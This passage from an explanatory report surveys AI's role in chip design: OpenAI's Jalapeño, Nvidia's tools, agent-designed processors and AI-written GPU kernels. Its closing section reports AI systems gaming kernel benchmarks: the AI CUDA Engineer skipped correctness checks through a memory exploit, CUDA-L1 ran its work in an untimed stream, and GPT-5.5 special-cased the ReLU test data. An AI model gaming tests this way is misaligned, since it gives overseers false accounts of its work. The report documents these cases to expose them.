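Sources measure the length of the project from different starting points. ServeTheHome reports from OpenAI's presentation that the nine months run from the first RTL code, and that the architecture dates from late 2024. Peddie, in *OpenAI’s Jalapeño*, and Shan and colleagues both count 16 months from a blank sheet. In an October 2025 podcast about the chip, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had been working with Broadcom for about 18 months (OpenAI, 2025).

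| Start of the count | Approximate date | Months until tape-out in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First work with Broadcom | April 2024 | 19 |
| Blank sheet, start of hiring | July 2024 | 16 |
| Concept for the architecture | Late 2024 | About 12 |
| First RTL code | February 2025 | 9 |

Futurum's *Jalapeño in Nine Months*, a consultancy's analysis, describes 18 to 24 months from concept to tape-out as fast for such a chip, while Tom's Hardware gives the same range as typical. This range is not comparable to OpenAI's nine months, which leave out the architecture work. The 16 months are a little unfair to OpenAI because they include hiring a team, which an established chip company would already have. A fair figure is probably 12 to 16 months, or 2 to 12 months faster than usual.

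The project may also have been slower than OpenAI had hoped. In February 2025, Reuters reported that the company expected to tape out its first chip in the first half of that year, according to TechNode's *OpenAI's first AI chip to tape out at TSMC* (2025). By OpenAI's count, the RTL work on Jalapeño was just beginning then. Reuters' sources may have been too optimistic, or OpenAI may have dropped an earlier design. The report described a chip focused on training, whereas Jalapeño is for inference.

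AI accounts for some of the speed, but there are several other explanations:

- **Broadcom's existing designs.** Tom's Hardware notes that Broadcom reuses much of its logic from one customer's chip to the next. Futurum adds that Broadcom had spent a decade developing the packaging and networking that such chips need, much of it for Google's TPUs.
- **An experienced team.** In October 2024, OpenAI's chip team had only about 20 people, but the engineers leading it had worked on Google's TPUs, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *OpenAI to design “inference AI” chip with Broadcom and TSMC* (2024). By February 2025 the team had grown to 40, as Capital Brief's *OpenAI finalising first custom chip design, says Reuters* reported.
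- **A fresh start.** OpenAI did not have to support older software or earlier versions of the chip.
- **Better design tools.** The team used XLS, a language that describes circuits at a higher level than RTL and makes late changes easier. According to ServeTheHome, major changes went in until the day of the RTL freeze.

Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware work, said that the team ran hundreds of AI agents overnight, according to Futurum. The agents ran verification, timing and area jobs, read the logs, looked for the causes of failures and adjusted the tools' settings. Verification is a large part of a chip project, so this could have saved more time than the circuit rewrites did, but Ho did not say how much time it saved.

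On the podcast, Brockman said that human designers could have found all the optimisations the models had produced. He came closest to giving a number when he said that an expert would often say a change was already on their list, but that it would have taken them another month to get to it. He was talking only about optimising circuits, but if that month were the whole saving, AI would have shortened a 16-month project by about 6%. He later told CNBC that the amount of time the models had cut from the schedule "was very surprising to us", as All About Circuits reports.

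AI's share is therefore between about a month and the whole gap of up to a year. I expect it is nearer the lower end, because Broadcom and an experienced team could account for much of the rest. Futurum suggests watching whether OpenAI's second chip arrives faster. A faster second chip would show that the speed was repeatable, but not that AI was the cause, because the second team can also reuse the first chip's design.

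OpenAI taped out the design in November 2025. Shan and colleagues report that a revised version, with about 25% better performance per watt, was already in the factory by August 2026.

### Where Jalapeño's efficiency comes from

Jalapeño's 90% lead over Nvidia's GB200 in work per watt was the largest of three that OpenAI published in August 2026. On two larger open models, the chip did about 1.5 and 1.7 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's GB300 at peak throughput. Across all three models, it completed requests in about 28% to 60% of the time the Nvidia systems needed. OpenAI based all the per-watt figures on the chips' rated power, although Jalapeño's sustained power draw never exceeded 550 watts, compared with its 700-watt rating.

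Shan and colleagues watched some of the tests in OpenAI's laboratory, but OpenAI supplied all the numbers. They consider Nvidia's newer Rubin a fairer comparison because it uses the same new generation of memory as Jalapeño. Compared with early results for Rubin, Jalapeño still produced more tokens per megawatt but only about as many per dollar. The Rubin results used speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens for the large one to check. Jalapeño was tested without it, so it may have more room to improve.

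Most of the advantage seems to come from the architecture, which people chose. A chip wastes time and energy when data has to travel far, so OpenAI's engineers divided Jalapeño's cores and memory into slices, giving each group of cores its own part of the memory nearby. A separate fast network handles the most common exchanges between cores. The same chips both process the prompt and generate the reply, so OpenAI does not need to move a conversation's stored data from one set of chips to another. Fast new memory also helps. Peddie likewise attributes the efficiency to the architecture.

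The models' circuit rewrites can explain only a small part of the lead. By the earlier estimate, they made room for 12% more arithmetic units. Even if that had made the whole chip 12% better per watt, a 50% lead would still have been 34% without the rewrites, and a 90% lead would have been 70%. AI also wrote fast kernels for Jalapeño, which improved its software, not its circuits.

Jalapeño is not designed for training, so it contributes to a feedback loop only indirectly. It can help to train better models if it takes over other work from GPUs, which OpenAI can then use for training. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026), OpenAI still depends heavily on Nvidia and other suppliers.

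### Nvidia's tools

Nvidia has used AI in chip design for longer than OpenAI has, and much of that work does not involve language models. Its chief scientist, Bill Dally, described several systems in March 2026. One, NVCell, lays out standard cells. Nvidia has to redesign 2,500 to 3,000 of these cells when it adopts a new manufacturing process. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says AI cuts 10-month, eight-engineer GPU design task to overnight job*, the redesign used to take eight engineers about ten months, and a single GPU can now do it overnight.

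*How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* explains that NVCell first generates layouts with a genetic algorithm, which combines and varies the best candidates. A reinforcement learning program then fixes violations of the factory's rules, such as wires that are too close together. The program receives a reward for each violation it removes and a small penalty for each step. NVCell saves engineers 80 months of work, which is a large gain in productivity, but Nvidia needs a new cell library only when it changes manufacturing processes. The gain shortens a chip's schedule only if other work would have had to wait for the cells.

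Another system, PrefixRL, designs adders and similar circuits by trial and error. One of its 64-bit adders is 25% smaller than the equivalent from standard commercial tools. Dally calls some of the results "totally bizarre designs that no human would ever come up with" and says they are 20 to 30% better than human designs. Brockman, by contrast, said OpenAI's experts recognised its optimisations as ideas they already had. The difference may arise because a language model learns from code and text that people wrote, whereas PrefixRL learns only from the measured quality of its own circuits. But the two men were also describing different circuits, and neither made a controlled comparison.

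Nvidia uses language models mainly to help its engineers. It made ChipNeMo and BugNeMo by further training Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on its internal documents, including the RTL of every GPU it has made. ChipNeMo answers junior designers' questions, which saves senior engineers time. The models can also write short pieces of code and summarise bug reports. Dally says that Nvidia is still a long way from an AI that designs a GPU on its own, and that verification remains the longest stage.

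### A chip-design model for sale

OpenAI also plans to sell its chip-design skills to others. In September 2026 Synopsys (2026) and OpenAI announced a multi-year agreement to develop GPT-Synopsys, a model trained specifically to use Synopsys's design software. General-purpose models can already run such tools, but the new model is supposed to use them as an expert would. Engineers would set the targets and review the results.

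Chip design suits this kind of training because the tools can check much of the model's work automatically. OpenAI says it wants to base its models' development on such trusted evaluators. According to Synopsys, the two companies will share the revenue, the model will run on OpenAI's computers, and customers' designs will not become training data. Some chip companies are already trying out the technology. The announcement gave no price or release date and, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design*, did not specify who would own the designs the model produces. Cadence already offers a competing agent, ChipStack, which runs on other companies' models, including Google's Gemini.

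If GPT-Synopsys works well, OpenAI's rivals could use it, or a competing product, to improve their own chips. Every company that buys AMD's GPUs will also benefit from the improvements to them. The only improvements exclusive to OpenAI are those in Jalapeño, which it does not plan to sell.

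## Attempts to have AI design a whole chip

At OpenAI, AMD and Nvidia, engineers decided what to build and used AI for parts of the work. In 2026 several groups went further and gave AI agents a written brief for a complete processor or accelerator. They often describe the results as autonomous, but the word covers very different divisions of labour. Four questions help to tell them apart:

1. Who sets the goal, such as the chip's purpose and its targets for speed, power and area?
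2. Who chooses the architecture?
3. Who runs the design tools and corrects the faults they reveal?
4. Who signs off the result and accepts the cost if it is wrong?

### A processor from 219 words

Verkor, a chip-design start-up, has an agent called Design Conductor that runs on other companies' language models. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes how the agent designed VerCore, a small processor core, in 12 hours. VerCore uses RISC-V, an open standard for the instructions a processor can execute.

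The brief was only 219 words long, but it specified most of the architecture. The processor had to have a five-stage pipeline, which works like an assembly line for instructions, and it had to start instructions one at a time and keep them in order. The target clock speed was 1.6 gigahertz, with a limit of 1.5 clock cycles per instruction.

The agent wrote a design proposal and checked it by tracing instructions through the pipeline cycle by cycle. It then wrote and tested each module, and compared the whole core with Spike, a software model of a correct RISC-V processor. When their results differed, the agent searched the recorded signals for the cause. One early version, for example, kept executing instructions that it should have discarded after a jump. Once the tests passed, the agent used timing reports to speed up the slow circuits and ran open-source layout tools to produce the file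 that a factory would need to make the chip.

VerCore has an estimated clock speed of 1.48 gigahertz, based on ASAP7, an academic model of a 7-nanometre process. It scored 3,261 on CoreMark, a standard test for small processors. Krishna and colleagues compare its performance to that of an entry-level Intel Celeron from 2011. Kundu points out in *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch* that nobody had manufactured VerCore, and that Verkor had checked it only in simulation. Without its caches, the core takes up 2,809 square micrometres, so about 300,000 copies would fit on a die the size of Jalapeño's.

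Automatic processor design is older than language-model agents. *Pushing the Limits of Machine Design* (2023) describes a program that took less than five hours to design a RISC-V processor from examples of inputs and outputs. The processor performed about as well as Intel's 80486SX, a chip from the early 1990s.

### An accelerator with no public model to copy

Some people in the industry objected that the language models Verkor used had probably seen RISC-V cores in their training data. Krishna and colleagues call this objection "specious", but their next project is better evidence against it. *Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) reports that a new version of the agent, using models from April 2026, designed an accelerator called VerTQ in 80 hours. VerTQ implements TurboQuant, a Google method for compressing the data a language model stores about the text it is processing.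 Google had announced the method only weeks earlier, and Verkor knew of no existing hardware for it. The agent's models may still have seen similar arithmetic circuits in training.

The agent had more freedom in designing VerTQ than in designing VerCore. The user suggested placing the unit in front of the memory and fixed the clock speed and number format, but the agent worked out the internal structure. The design has 5,129 arithmetic units and compresses the stored data 4.3-fold. It took about 12 times as many tokens to produce as VerCore.

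Verkor had too few simulation servers to test VerTQ thoroughly. Its only test with all the layers of a real model used a context of 64 tokens, but compression matters most for long texts. Verkor also doesn't report tokens per second, so we can't tell whether VerTQ would be better than a GPU at the same job.

### Redwood's measured and projected speed

In August 2026 Architect Labs, a Californian start-up with $24 million in seed funding, presented Redwood, an accelerator for robots, drones and other devices with limited power. According to *Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip beats NVIDIA’s Jetson Orin Nano* (Buntz, 2026), two human architects drafted the specification, and the company's AI system turned it into a design in less than two weeks. The system also wrote the tests, firmware and kernels. Redwood runs on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits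 engineers can reconfigure by loading a new file. According to a Russian-language article, *ИИ сам спроектировал чип для ИИ*, a new version was running within 48 hours of a change to the specification.

In the only direct measurement, Redwood produced 12.1 tokens a second on the FPGA with Qwen3 0.6B, a small open model, and Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano produced 28. An FPGA runs circuits much more slowly than a chip made for the purpose, and Redwood's clock ran at 250 megahertz compared with the Jetson's 1,020. Architect Labs projects that a version made in a Samsung 8-nanometre process would produce 49 tokens a second on 1.335 watts, compared with 2.59 watts for the Jetson. That version would be 1.75 times as fast as the Jetson and produce 3.4 times as many tokens for the same energy.

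The projected speed is almost exactly what Redwood would reach if it did the same work in each clock cycle but ran at the Jetson's clock speed: 12.1 × 1,020 ÷ 250 = 49.4 tokens a second. To generate each token, the chip has to read nearly all of the model's 0.6 billion parameters. If each parameter takes up one byte, 12.1 tokens a second require about 7 gigabytes of data a second, and 49 tokens a second require about 29. A faster clock in the accelerator does not make the memory faster, so the projection holds only if the finished product has enough memory bandwidth.

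In *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon*, Peddie calls the project "a prototype and a projection". Architect Labs is now preparing a version for TSMC's factories instead of Samsung's, so the first real chip will not test the projection directly. Nvidia has also announced a successor to the Jetson Orin Nano for the first half of 2027, promising twice the inference performance of the current Super version.

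### A model that looked for improvements to its own chip

Architect Labs also ran an experiment that it calls an early form of recursive self-improvement. It connected Qwen3, running on Redwood, to its design system and had the model look for ways to speed up the model's own operations. The system found several possible improvements to the circuit timing and the kernels.

The experiment does form a loop, and each cycle can be quick on an FPGA because a new design does not have to be manufactured. But Qwen3 would have made much the same suggestions running on any other chip, so Redwood contributed little beyond computing time. Faster hardware also does not make Qwen3 better at chip design, because the model stays the same. For the gains to compound, somebody would have to use the extra computing power to train a better model or search through more designs. The published results do not include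 how much faster Redwood became.

### Agents that improve a mature processor

*From Seed to BLOOM* (Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes a stronger test, an attempt at the University of California, Berkeley, to have agents improve BOOM, an open-source processor that experts had already developed for more than a decade. Agents based on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each studied one part of the processor and proposed a change. Other agents wrote the RTL, fixed bugs, shortened the slowest signal paths and merged the best versions.

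In less than a month and without human intervention, the agents made BOOM 2.34 times as fast on a standard set of programs. The new version, BLOOM, completes 85% more instructions per cycle and has a 27% higher clock speed. It is 33% larger, so its speed per unit of area rose by about 76%. The Berkeley team ran all 30 trillion instructions of the test programs to check the result, though the clock speed is an estimate for an old 130-nanometre process.

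BLOOM is the best evidence so far that agents can do much of an architect's work, but the one-month figure does not include the many months the team spent designing the loop. In the first version, agents looking for the processor's main bottlenecks kept returning to the same few parts, so the researchers assigned them to different parts. Later, when gains in instructions per cycle levelled off, the researchers changed the goal to total running time.

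*LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (Itoh and Kadomoto, 2026) describes a University of Tokyo project that kept a person more closely involved. The person set the goal for each stage, suggested the main architectural steps and approved the work, while agents did the detailed design. The resulting core does 12% more work per clock cycle than the best published open-source core in the paper's comparison, but runs at a lower clock speed. One design change helped over 10 rounds of a test program but made the core about 10% slower over 8,000. The agents found the slowdown by running the design on an FPGA, more than three hours before a full simulation showed it.

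| Design | Goal | Architecture | Running the tools | Sign-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jalapeño | People | People | Engineers with AI agents | People |
| VerCore | People | Mostly people | AI | No chip made |
| VerTQ | People | Mostly AI | AI | No chip made |
| Redwood | People | People in outline, AI in detail | AI | No chip made yet |
| BLOOM | People | People for the original, AI for the changes | AI, in a loop that people built | No chip made |
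| Tokyo core | People | People in outline, AI in detail | AI | A person, for an FPGA |

*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one person directing a group of AI agents took five weeks to bring a small network from application to tape-out, the point at which a design is sent to the factory. The design shared a manufacturing run with other people's chips, which keeps the cost of a mistake low.

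People set the goal in every case, though in *A3D* (Nallathambi, Knight and colleagues, 2026) AI agents do a small part of this task. A person chooses a scientific program, and the agents find the functions in it that take the most time and design accelerators for them.

### What agents can and cannot do as architects

Wang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *ArchEval*, tested four agents on 20 design problems, such as writing the rule by which a cache decides which data to discard. Simulators compared each design with an existing one. The agents attempted every problem with three levels of support:

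- **Full support.** The agent could test a design in a ready-made setup, read the result and try again.
- **Source code only.** The agent received the simulator's code but had to build its own experiments.
- **No simulator.** The agent had to submit a design based on a description of the workload and the limits.

With full support, all four agents matched or beat the existing designs overall. Without a simulator, only GPT-5.5 did. Its designs averaged 1.21 times the performance of the existing ones and beat them 65% of the time. However, its performance predictions passed the test in only 15% of cases. The other agents often produced designs that worked, but could not tell which of them would be fastest. Wang and colleagues conclude that today's agents are useful assistants for optimisation but cannot act as autonomous architects.

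Each agent made only one attempt at each problem and setting, and OpenAI has released several stronger models since GPT-5.5. BLOOM's success does not contradict the result, because its agents received constant feedback from simulators. The weakness matters most early in a large project, when architects must choose between designs that nobody can yet fully simulate.

An agent that receives feedback might get good results without understanding hardware, simply by trying many settings and keeping the best. Sharan, Chirkov and Abbasloo (2026), in *Do AI Agents Understand Computer Architecture?*, tested this at Microsoft Research by giving the same agent the same problem in two forms. The agent had to choose 15 properties of an AI accelerator, such as the size of its caches, to make nine matrix multiplications run as fast as possible. The properties had their real names in one form and were anonymous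 numbers between 0 and 1 in the other. Some runs added a second agent to review the search and suggest where to look next.

| Agent's information | Best time (microseconds) | Average of each run's best | Simulations per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real names | 709.9 | 718.9 | 58 |
| Real names, with critic | 713.8 | 744.2 | 128 |
| Anonymous, with critic | 719.3 | 781.0 | 151 |
| Anonymous | 750.1 | 819.9 | 194 |

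With real names and no critic, the agent's average result was 12.3% faster and took 70% fewer simulations. Its best design beat a model of Nvidia's H200 by 5.4%, but that design only had to handle nine operations, while the H200 has to handle everything its customers run.

Sharan and colleagues report that the critic recovered most of the advantage of knowing the names. This is true of the best designs, which came within 0.8% of each other when both agents had a critic. On average, though, the critic closed only about 39 microseconds of the 101-microsecond gap between the two agents that worked alone. Knowledge of hardware therefore seems to help more than comparing only the best designs would suggest. With five or six runs per condition, all these differences are uncertain, and Sharan and colleagues do not claim to have answered the question in their title.

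### Ricursive Intelligence's plan for whole chips

Ricursive Intelligence, founded by AlphaChip's creators Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, appears to have far more money than Verkor or Architect Labs. In its launch announcement, Ricursive Intelligence (2025) reported $35 million in funding at a valuation of $750 million. Less than two months later, Ricursive Intelligence (2026) announced another $300 million at a valuation of $4 billion, with Nvidia's venture capital arm among the investors. The company aims to use AI to design better chips, and to use those chips to develop better AI.

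Ricursive optimises the whole chip at once instead of block by block, according to Infobae. This could help where two components in different blocks exchange a lot of data. If engineers fix the borders between blocks first, software that works on one block can move its component to the border but not across it. A program that works on the whole chip could put the two side by side. But the search is much harder because the program has far more components to place. Goldie and Mirhoseini say their system produces wavy layouts, and they have promised more details.

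Ricursive's announcements refer to every stage of chip design, but etn.se's *AI ska ge snabbare chipdesign* describes a narrower product that starts once the specification, architecture, RTL and verification are finished. By that description, Ricursive would automate much of the work of running the design tools and leave the goal and architecture to its customers.

Ricursive Intelligence has so far shown more progress with language models than with chips. In November 2026 it released Ripple-65B Preview, an open-weight model that cost $32 million to develop and scored 80.5% on TerminalBench 2.1, a test of agentic coding. The company's *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* says that a variant of the model powers its chip-design platform, but gives no results for any chip. In October, Infobae reported no new contracts with manufacturers and no dates for mass production.

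### Where people are still needed

Agents still need precise specifications from people. When Verkor left out the limit on cycles per instruction, Design Conductor sometimes produced a much slower processor. The newer version of Design Conductor sometimes set its own targets too high. A company also has to decide which chip its customers will want in two or three years, which no simulator can test.

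People also have to build tests that agents cannot cheat. An agent that can see or change the scoring program may exploit its flaws instead of improving the chip. *CHIA* (Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes the software behind BLOOM, which keeps agents apart from the tools that judge their work. The separation also protects factories' confidential process data. Because of this confidentiality, the researchers could not show BLOOM's agents a modern process, so the agents had to work with the old 130-nanometre one.

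Sign-off is hard to delegate because mistakes are expensive. Krishna and colleagues say a set of masks for a 2-nanometre chip costs more than $30 million, and they name human review as the main bottleneck in their work. Their remedy is for engineers to think through the main limits on power, performance and area before the agent starts. Better automatic checks could reduce review, but a company would still have to decide when the evidence was good enough to justify paying for the masks.

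Verkor expects teams with such agents to tape out the most complex chips in three to six months, instead of 18 to 36. VerCore and VerTQ are too small to test that forecast. VerTQ would occupy 5.7 square millimetres in a 16-nanometre process, less than 1% of the area of Jalapeño's main die. A full accelerator also needs memory connections, networking and packaging that work together.

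## AI-written code that gets more work out of existing chips

A new chip design takes years to reach a data centre, but a new kernel can run on the chips already there. Kernels largely determine how much of a chip's theoretical speed its owner gets, and language models now write them at Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. Single kernels often become much faster, but the best-documented gain for a whole training run is about 1%, and some of the largest reported speed-ups turned out to be false.

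### Why chips run below their rated speed

An accelerator's rated speed counts only arithmetic. Before the chip can multiply two numbers, they have to travel from the main memory to a small, fast memory beside the arithmetic units, which sit idle if the numbers arrive late. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, a set of kernel-writing tasks from Nvidia, calculate the shortest possible running time of a kernel as the larger of two times:

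T = max(operations ÷ operations per second, bytes moved ÷ bytes per second)

One of their examples, a step from a language model on Nvidia's B200 GPU, moves 126 megabytes of data and performs 427 operations per byte. At 8 terabytes a second, moving the data takes about 0.016 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes 0.06 milliseconds, so it limits the speed. When a model generates text for a single user, data movement is the limit instead, because the chip uses each weight it fetches only once per token (Yang, Xu and colleagues, *EdgeALM*, 2026).

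Most kernels fall short of even this limit, because they fetch the same numbers repeatedly or leave the arithmetic units idle during each fetch. Multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices shows both problems. Each of the 16 numbers in the result is computed from a row of the first matrix and a column of the second, which takes four multiplications, so there are 64 in all. Suppose that a chip can do two multiplications and fetch two numbers per clock cycle, and that storing the results takes no time.

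The simplest kernel works out one result at a time. It fetches eight numbers for each of the 16 results, or 128 in total, which takes 64 cycles. The multiplications take another 32 cycles, for a total of 96.

A better kernel uses tiling. It cuts each matrix into four 2-by-2 tiles, fetches one tile from each matrix (eight numbers) and does eight multiplications with them, using every number twice. Eight such steps fetch 64 numbers instead of 128, and the total time falls to 64 cycles.

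The kernel can also fetch the next pair of tiles while the chip multiplies the current pair. Each job takes four cycles, so the arithmetic units never wait after the first fetch. The total is now 4 + 32 = 36 cycles, only four more than the chip's minimum of 32. The same chip produces the same answer 2.7 times as fast.

Larger tiles need fewer fetches but take up more of the fast memory. The best size depends on the chip, the shape of the matrices and what else is using the memory. Engineers can test many sizes for every new shape, which interrupts research, or write a general rule by hand, which takes deep knowledge of the hardware. In 2025 Google reported that an AI had written a better rule than the company's experts had.

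### AlphaEvolve's search for better programs

AlphaEvolve is a coding agent from Google DeepMind that improves programs by a kind of evolution. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator that runs and scores any version of the program. AlphaEvolve then picks an earlier version from its database and prompts a language model to suggest an edit, including a few other versions as inspiration. The evaluator scores the edited program, which goes into the database, and the best versions become starting points for further edits.

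*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) used two Gemini models, a faster one that produced many ideas and a stronger one that contributed occasional better ones. The evaluator can try each program on easy cases first, so that it wastes little time on bad ones, and can use about 100 computing hours to test a good one. In tests on two mathematical problems, the results were clearly worse when the model kept editing the original program instead of building on earlier successes. On one of the problems, they were also worse when the system used only a small language model. This last result suggests that a better Gemini makes a better AlphaEvolve, which matters for the feedback loop.

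Google's engineers used AlphaEvolve to find a better rule for choosing tile sizes. They collected matrix shapes from real use of an important kernel in Gemini's training, gave AlphaEvolve half of them to work with, and kept the other half for the final test. On Google's TPUs, the kernel ran 23% faster on average with AlphaEvolve's rule than with the experts' rule, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Google put the new rule into regular use.

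AlphaEvolve also edited a GPU version of FlashAttention, a widely used kernel for the attention step, in which a language model relates each token to the others. A compiler had already optimised this code, and engineers rarely edit it. AlphaEvolve made the kernel 32% faster and the code that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs 15% faster. Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), gives the kernel speedup as "up to" 32.5%. Google has not published how much time these changes saved for the whole model.

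A third result concerns Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine that has run out of memory cannot accept another job, even if half its processors are idle. AlphaEvolve wrote a short formula for choosing among the machines that have room for a job:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the fraction of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m is the fraction of its free memory. The last two terms lower the score least when c and m are equal, so the formula favours machines on which the job would use similar fractions of both. A machine where the job takes 20% of each scores −2.4. One where it takes 10% of the processors and 40% of the memory scores −4.75, so Borg would prefer the first. Google's measurements after the change showed that the formula recovers an average of 0.7% of its fleet's computing capacity.

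The fourth result, a simpler TPU circuit, is weaker evidence than it appears. AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit, and Google's designers checked the change and adopted it for an upcoming chip. But Novikov and colleagues say that the synthesis tools had independently found the same saving, so the finished chip would probably have been just as good without AlphaEvolve.

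A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the agent as a regular tool in the design of the next TPUs. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, said that one of AlphaEvolve's circuits was "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went straight into the silicon. The update gives no figure for the area or power the circuit saves. AlphaEvolve also took two days to find better rules for what a cache should discard, work that had previously taken people months. It reduced the extra data that Spanner, Google's database, writes to storage by 20%.

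Google now offers AlphaEvolve to other companies. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models, a far greater gain than Gemini's 1%, probably because Klarna's code had more room for improvement.

### What a 23% faster kernel is worth

The new tile sizes saved only 1% of Gemini's training time because the rest of the training took as long as before. Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl set out in 1967, gives the saving:

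fraction of total time saved = p × (1 − 1/s)

Here p is the kernel's share of the original running time, and s is the kernel's new speed divided by its old speed. For a kernel that is 23% faster, s is 1.23, and the part in brackets is 0.187. If the total saving was 1%, then p = 0.01 ÷ 0.187 = 0.053, so the kernel must have taken about 5% of the training time. Because the 1% is rounded, the true share could be from about 3% to 8%. If the share was 5%, speeding up the kernel could not have saved more than 5% of the training time.

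Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026) measured these shares on Nvidia GPUs in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* A language model with 70 billion parameters spent 86% of its time in matrix multiplication and attention kernels that experts had already heavily tuned. They treat these kernels as impossible to improve, which leaves 9% of the running time for AI to work on. The remaining time is mostly overhead, such as copying data. Based on how much GPT-5.6 sped up kernels in their tests, they estimate that it could realistically save 1.3% of the total running time. For a recommendation model, which chooses advertisements or posts, 58% of the time was open to improvement and they estimate a realistic saving of 8.6%.

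The estimate for language models may be too low, because AlphaEvolve sped up the two kinds of kernel that Agarwal and colleagues rule out, although it did so in Google's own software. By Amdahl's law, making the 70-billion-parameter model's tuned kernels 10% faster would save 7.8% of its running time. Cutting the time for all the kernels that Agarwal and colleagues consider improvable to zero would save only slightly more.

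### Kernels for new and unfamiliar chips

A new chip leaves more room for improvement, since nobody has yet spent years tuning its kernels. In August 2026 OpenAI reported that on Jalapeño, a new chip, AI-written code for selected attention and mixture-of-experts blocks of its GPT-OSS model ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code by its own experts. Mixture-of-experts blocks send each token through only a few of many parallel sub-networks. OpenAI did not say how much of the model's running time the selected blocks take up. If they took up half, a 1.8-fold speed-up would save 22% of the total. OpenAI also used Codex, its coding agent, to get three open-weight models that were not in the original plan running fast on the chip within two months.

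OpenAI had designed Jalapeño to be easy for AI to program. *A Case Study of a Multi-Agent Kernel-Optimization Loop* (Chun, October 2026) tested agents on a chip without that advantage, FuriosaAI's RNGD accelerator. Chun entered the agents in a competition to speed up three kernels on the chip. Programmers write for RNGD in a new, sparsely documented language, which the models had probably seen very little of in training.

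The agents, based on Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, therefore began by studying the chip. They summarised the manual and checked the summary against it, ran small experiments to measure the hardware, and wrote a list of rules, eventually 141, about which programs the compiler would accept. Then up to 36 agents at a time proposed designs and tested changes. After 12 days, the three kernels were 3.75, 11.2 and 19.2 times as fast as the organisers' versions, a geometric mean of 9.3. The entry ranked seventh among 79 teams on the public leaderboard.

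The average is so high partly because the organisers' kernels were slow. They took 4.6 to 21 times as long as the chip needs just to move the model's weights. The agents' kernels took 1.11 to 1.25 times as long as moving the weights, and this ratio is a better measure of their quality than the average. Chun did not run the agents without the initial study, so we don't know how much the study helped.

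The agents needed to test their changes on real hardware. At first they relied on the compiler's timing forecasts, but four changes that were predicted to save between 6.7% and 14% saved at most 2.7% on the chip.

Meta has to solve this problem on a much larger scale. In *KernelEvolve* (2025, updated July 2026), Meta's engineers describe an agent that writes kernels for the company's ad-recommendation models on Nvidia GPUs, AMD GPUs and Meta's own MTIA chips. New hardware arrives every 12 to 18 months, and an expert needs two to eight weeks to optimise a kernel for one platform. The agent does it in hours. Its kernels run up to 17 times as fast as standard versions in PyTorch, the framework most researchers use to build their models. That is again a best case, but Agarwal and colleagues found the most room for improvement in recommendation models like these.

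An AI-written kernel can also make a chip usable. If an MTIA chip lacks a kernel for even one step in preparing the data, Meta may have to run that step on separate servers. In one system, using separate servers raised the 99th-percentile response time from 61 to 97 milliseconds.

At Nvidia, Lin and colleagues had agents optimise 235 kernels taken from 124 AI models. The median result closed about 63% of the gap between a baseline program and the hardware's limit. A kernel's speed-up over PyTorch was almost useless for judging how close it was to that limit. Some kernels were ten times as fast as PyTorch and still took more than ten times as long as necessary. AMD is working with OpenAI on agents that would automate more of the work on kernels and compilers.

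### Programs that pass the test without doing the work

All these systems rely on automatic scores, and a program can sometimes get an excellent score without doing its job. The best-known case is the AI CUDA Engineer, an agent that the Japanese company Sakana AI announced in February 2025. (CUDA is Nvidia's system for programming its GPUs.) *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) reported speed-ups of up to 381 times, with a median of 1.34 across 250 tasks.

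A Twitter user who examined some of the kernels soon found that they were bogus, according to the newsletter Import AI (2025). Sakana then admitted that its system had found a "memory exploit" in the test code, which let some kernels avoid the check for correct answers (quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, 2025).

Such a test normally runs the original program, then the new kernel, and compares their answers. A kernel could cheat by finding the original's answer in memory and returning it instead of computing its own. It would then pass the test and appear extremely fast. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a search that keeps whatever scores best will also keep a cheat if it finds one.

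The 250 tasks came from *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that other researchers have since found more ways to fool. For one task, the correct answers are all around 0.0000025, but the test allowed errors of up to 0.01 at the precision Agarwal and colleagues used, so a kernel that returned only zeros would have passed. They had recorded a 283-fold speed-up for a kernel that wrote only 0.3% of its output. *CUDA-L1* (2025) describes an AI that moved its work to a second stream, a separate queue of jobs on the GPU that the timer did not count, which produced a false 18-fold speed-up.

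Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *KernelBench-Verified*, caught GPT-5.5 cheating on a test of ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The test data contained no negative numbers. GPT-5.5's kernel checked whether its input had the same shape as the test data and, if so, returned it unchanged, for a speed-up of 374 times.

Under stricter tests, GPT-5.5's average speed-up over PyTorch fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels were on average slower than the code they were meant to replace. Most of the fall came from switching on a standard feature of Nvidia's GPUs that the original benchmark had left off in PyTorch, rather than from exposing cheats. A weak baseline can inflate a result as much as a faulty test can, and critics of AlphaChip made the same point about its results. Unlike agents, the models in this study could not time their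 kernels and improve them.

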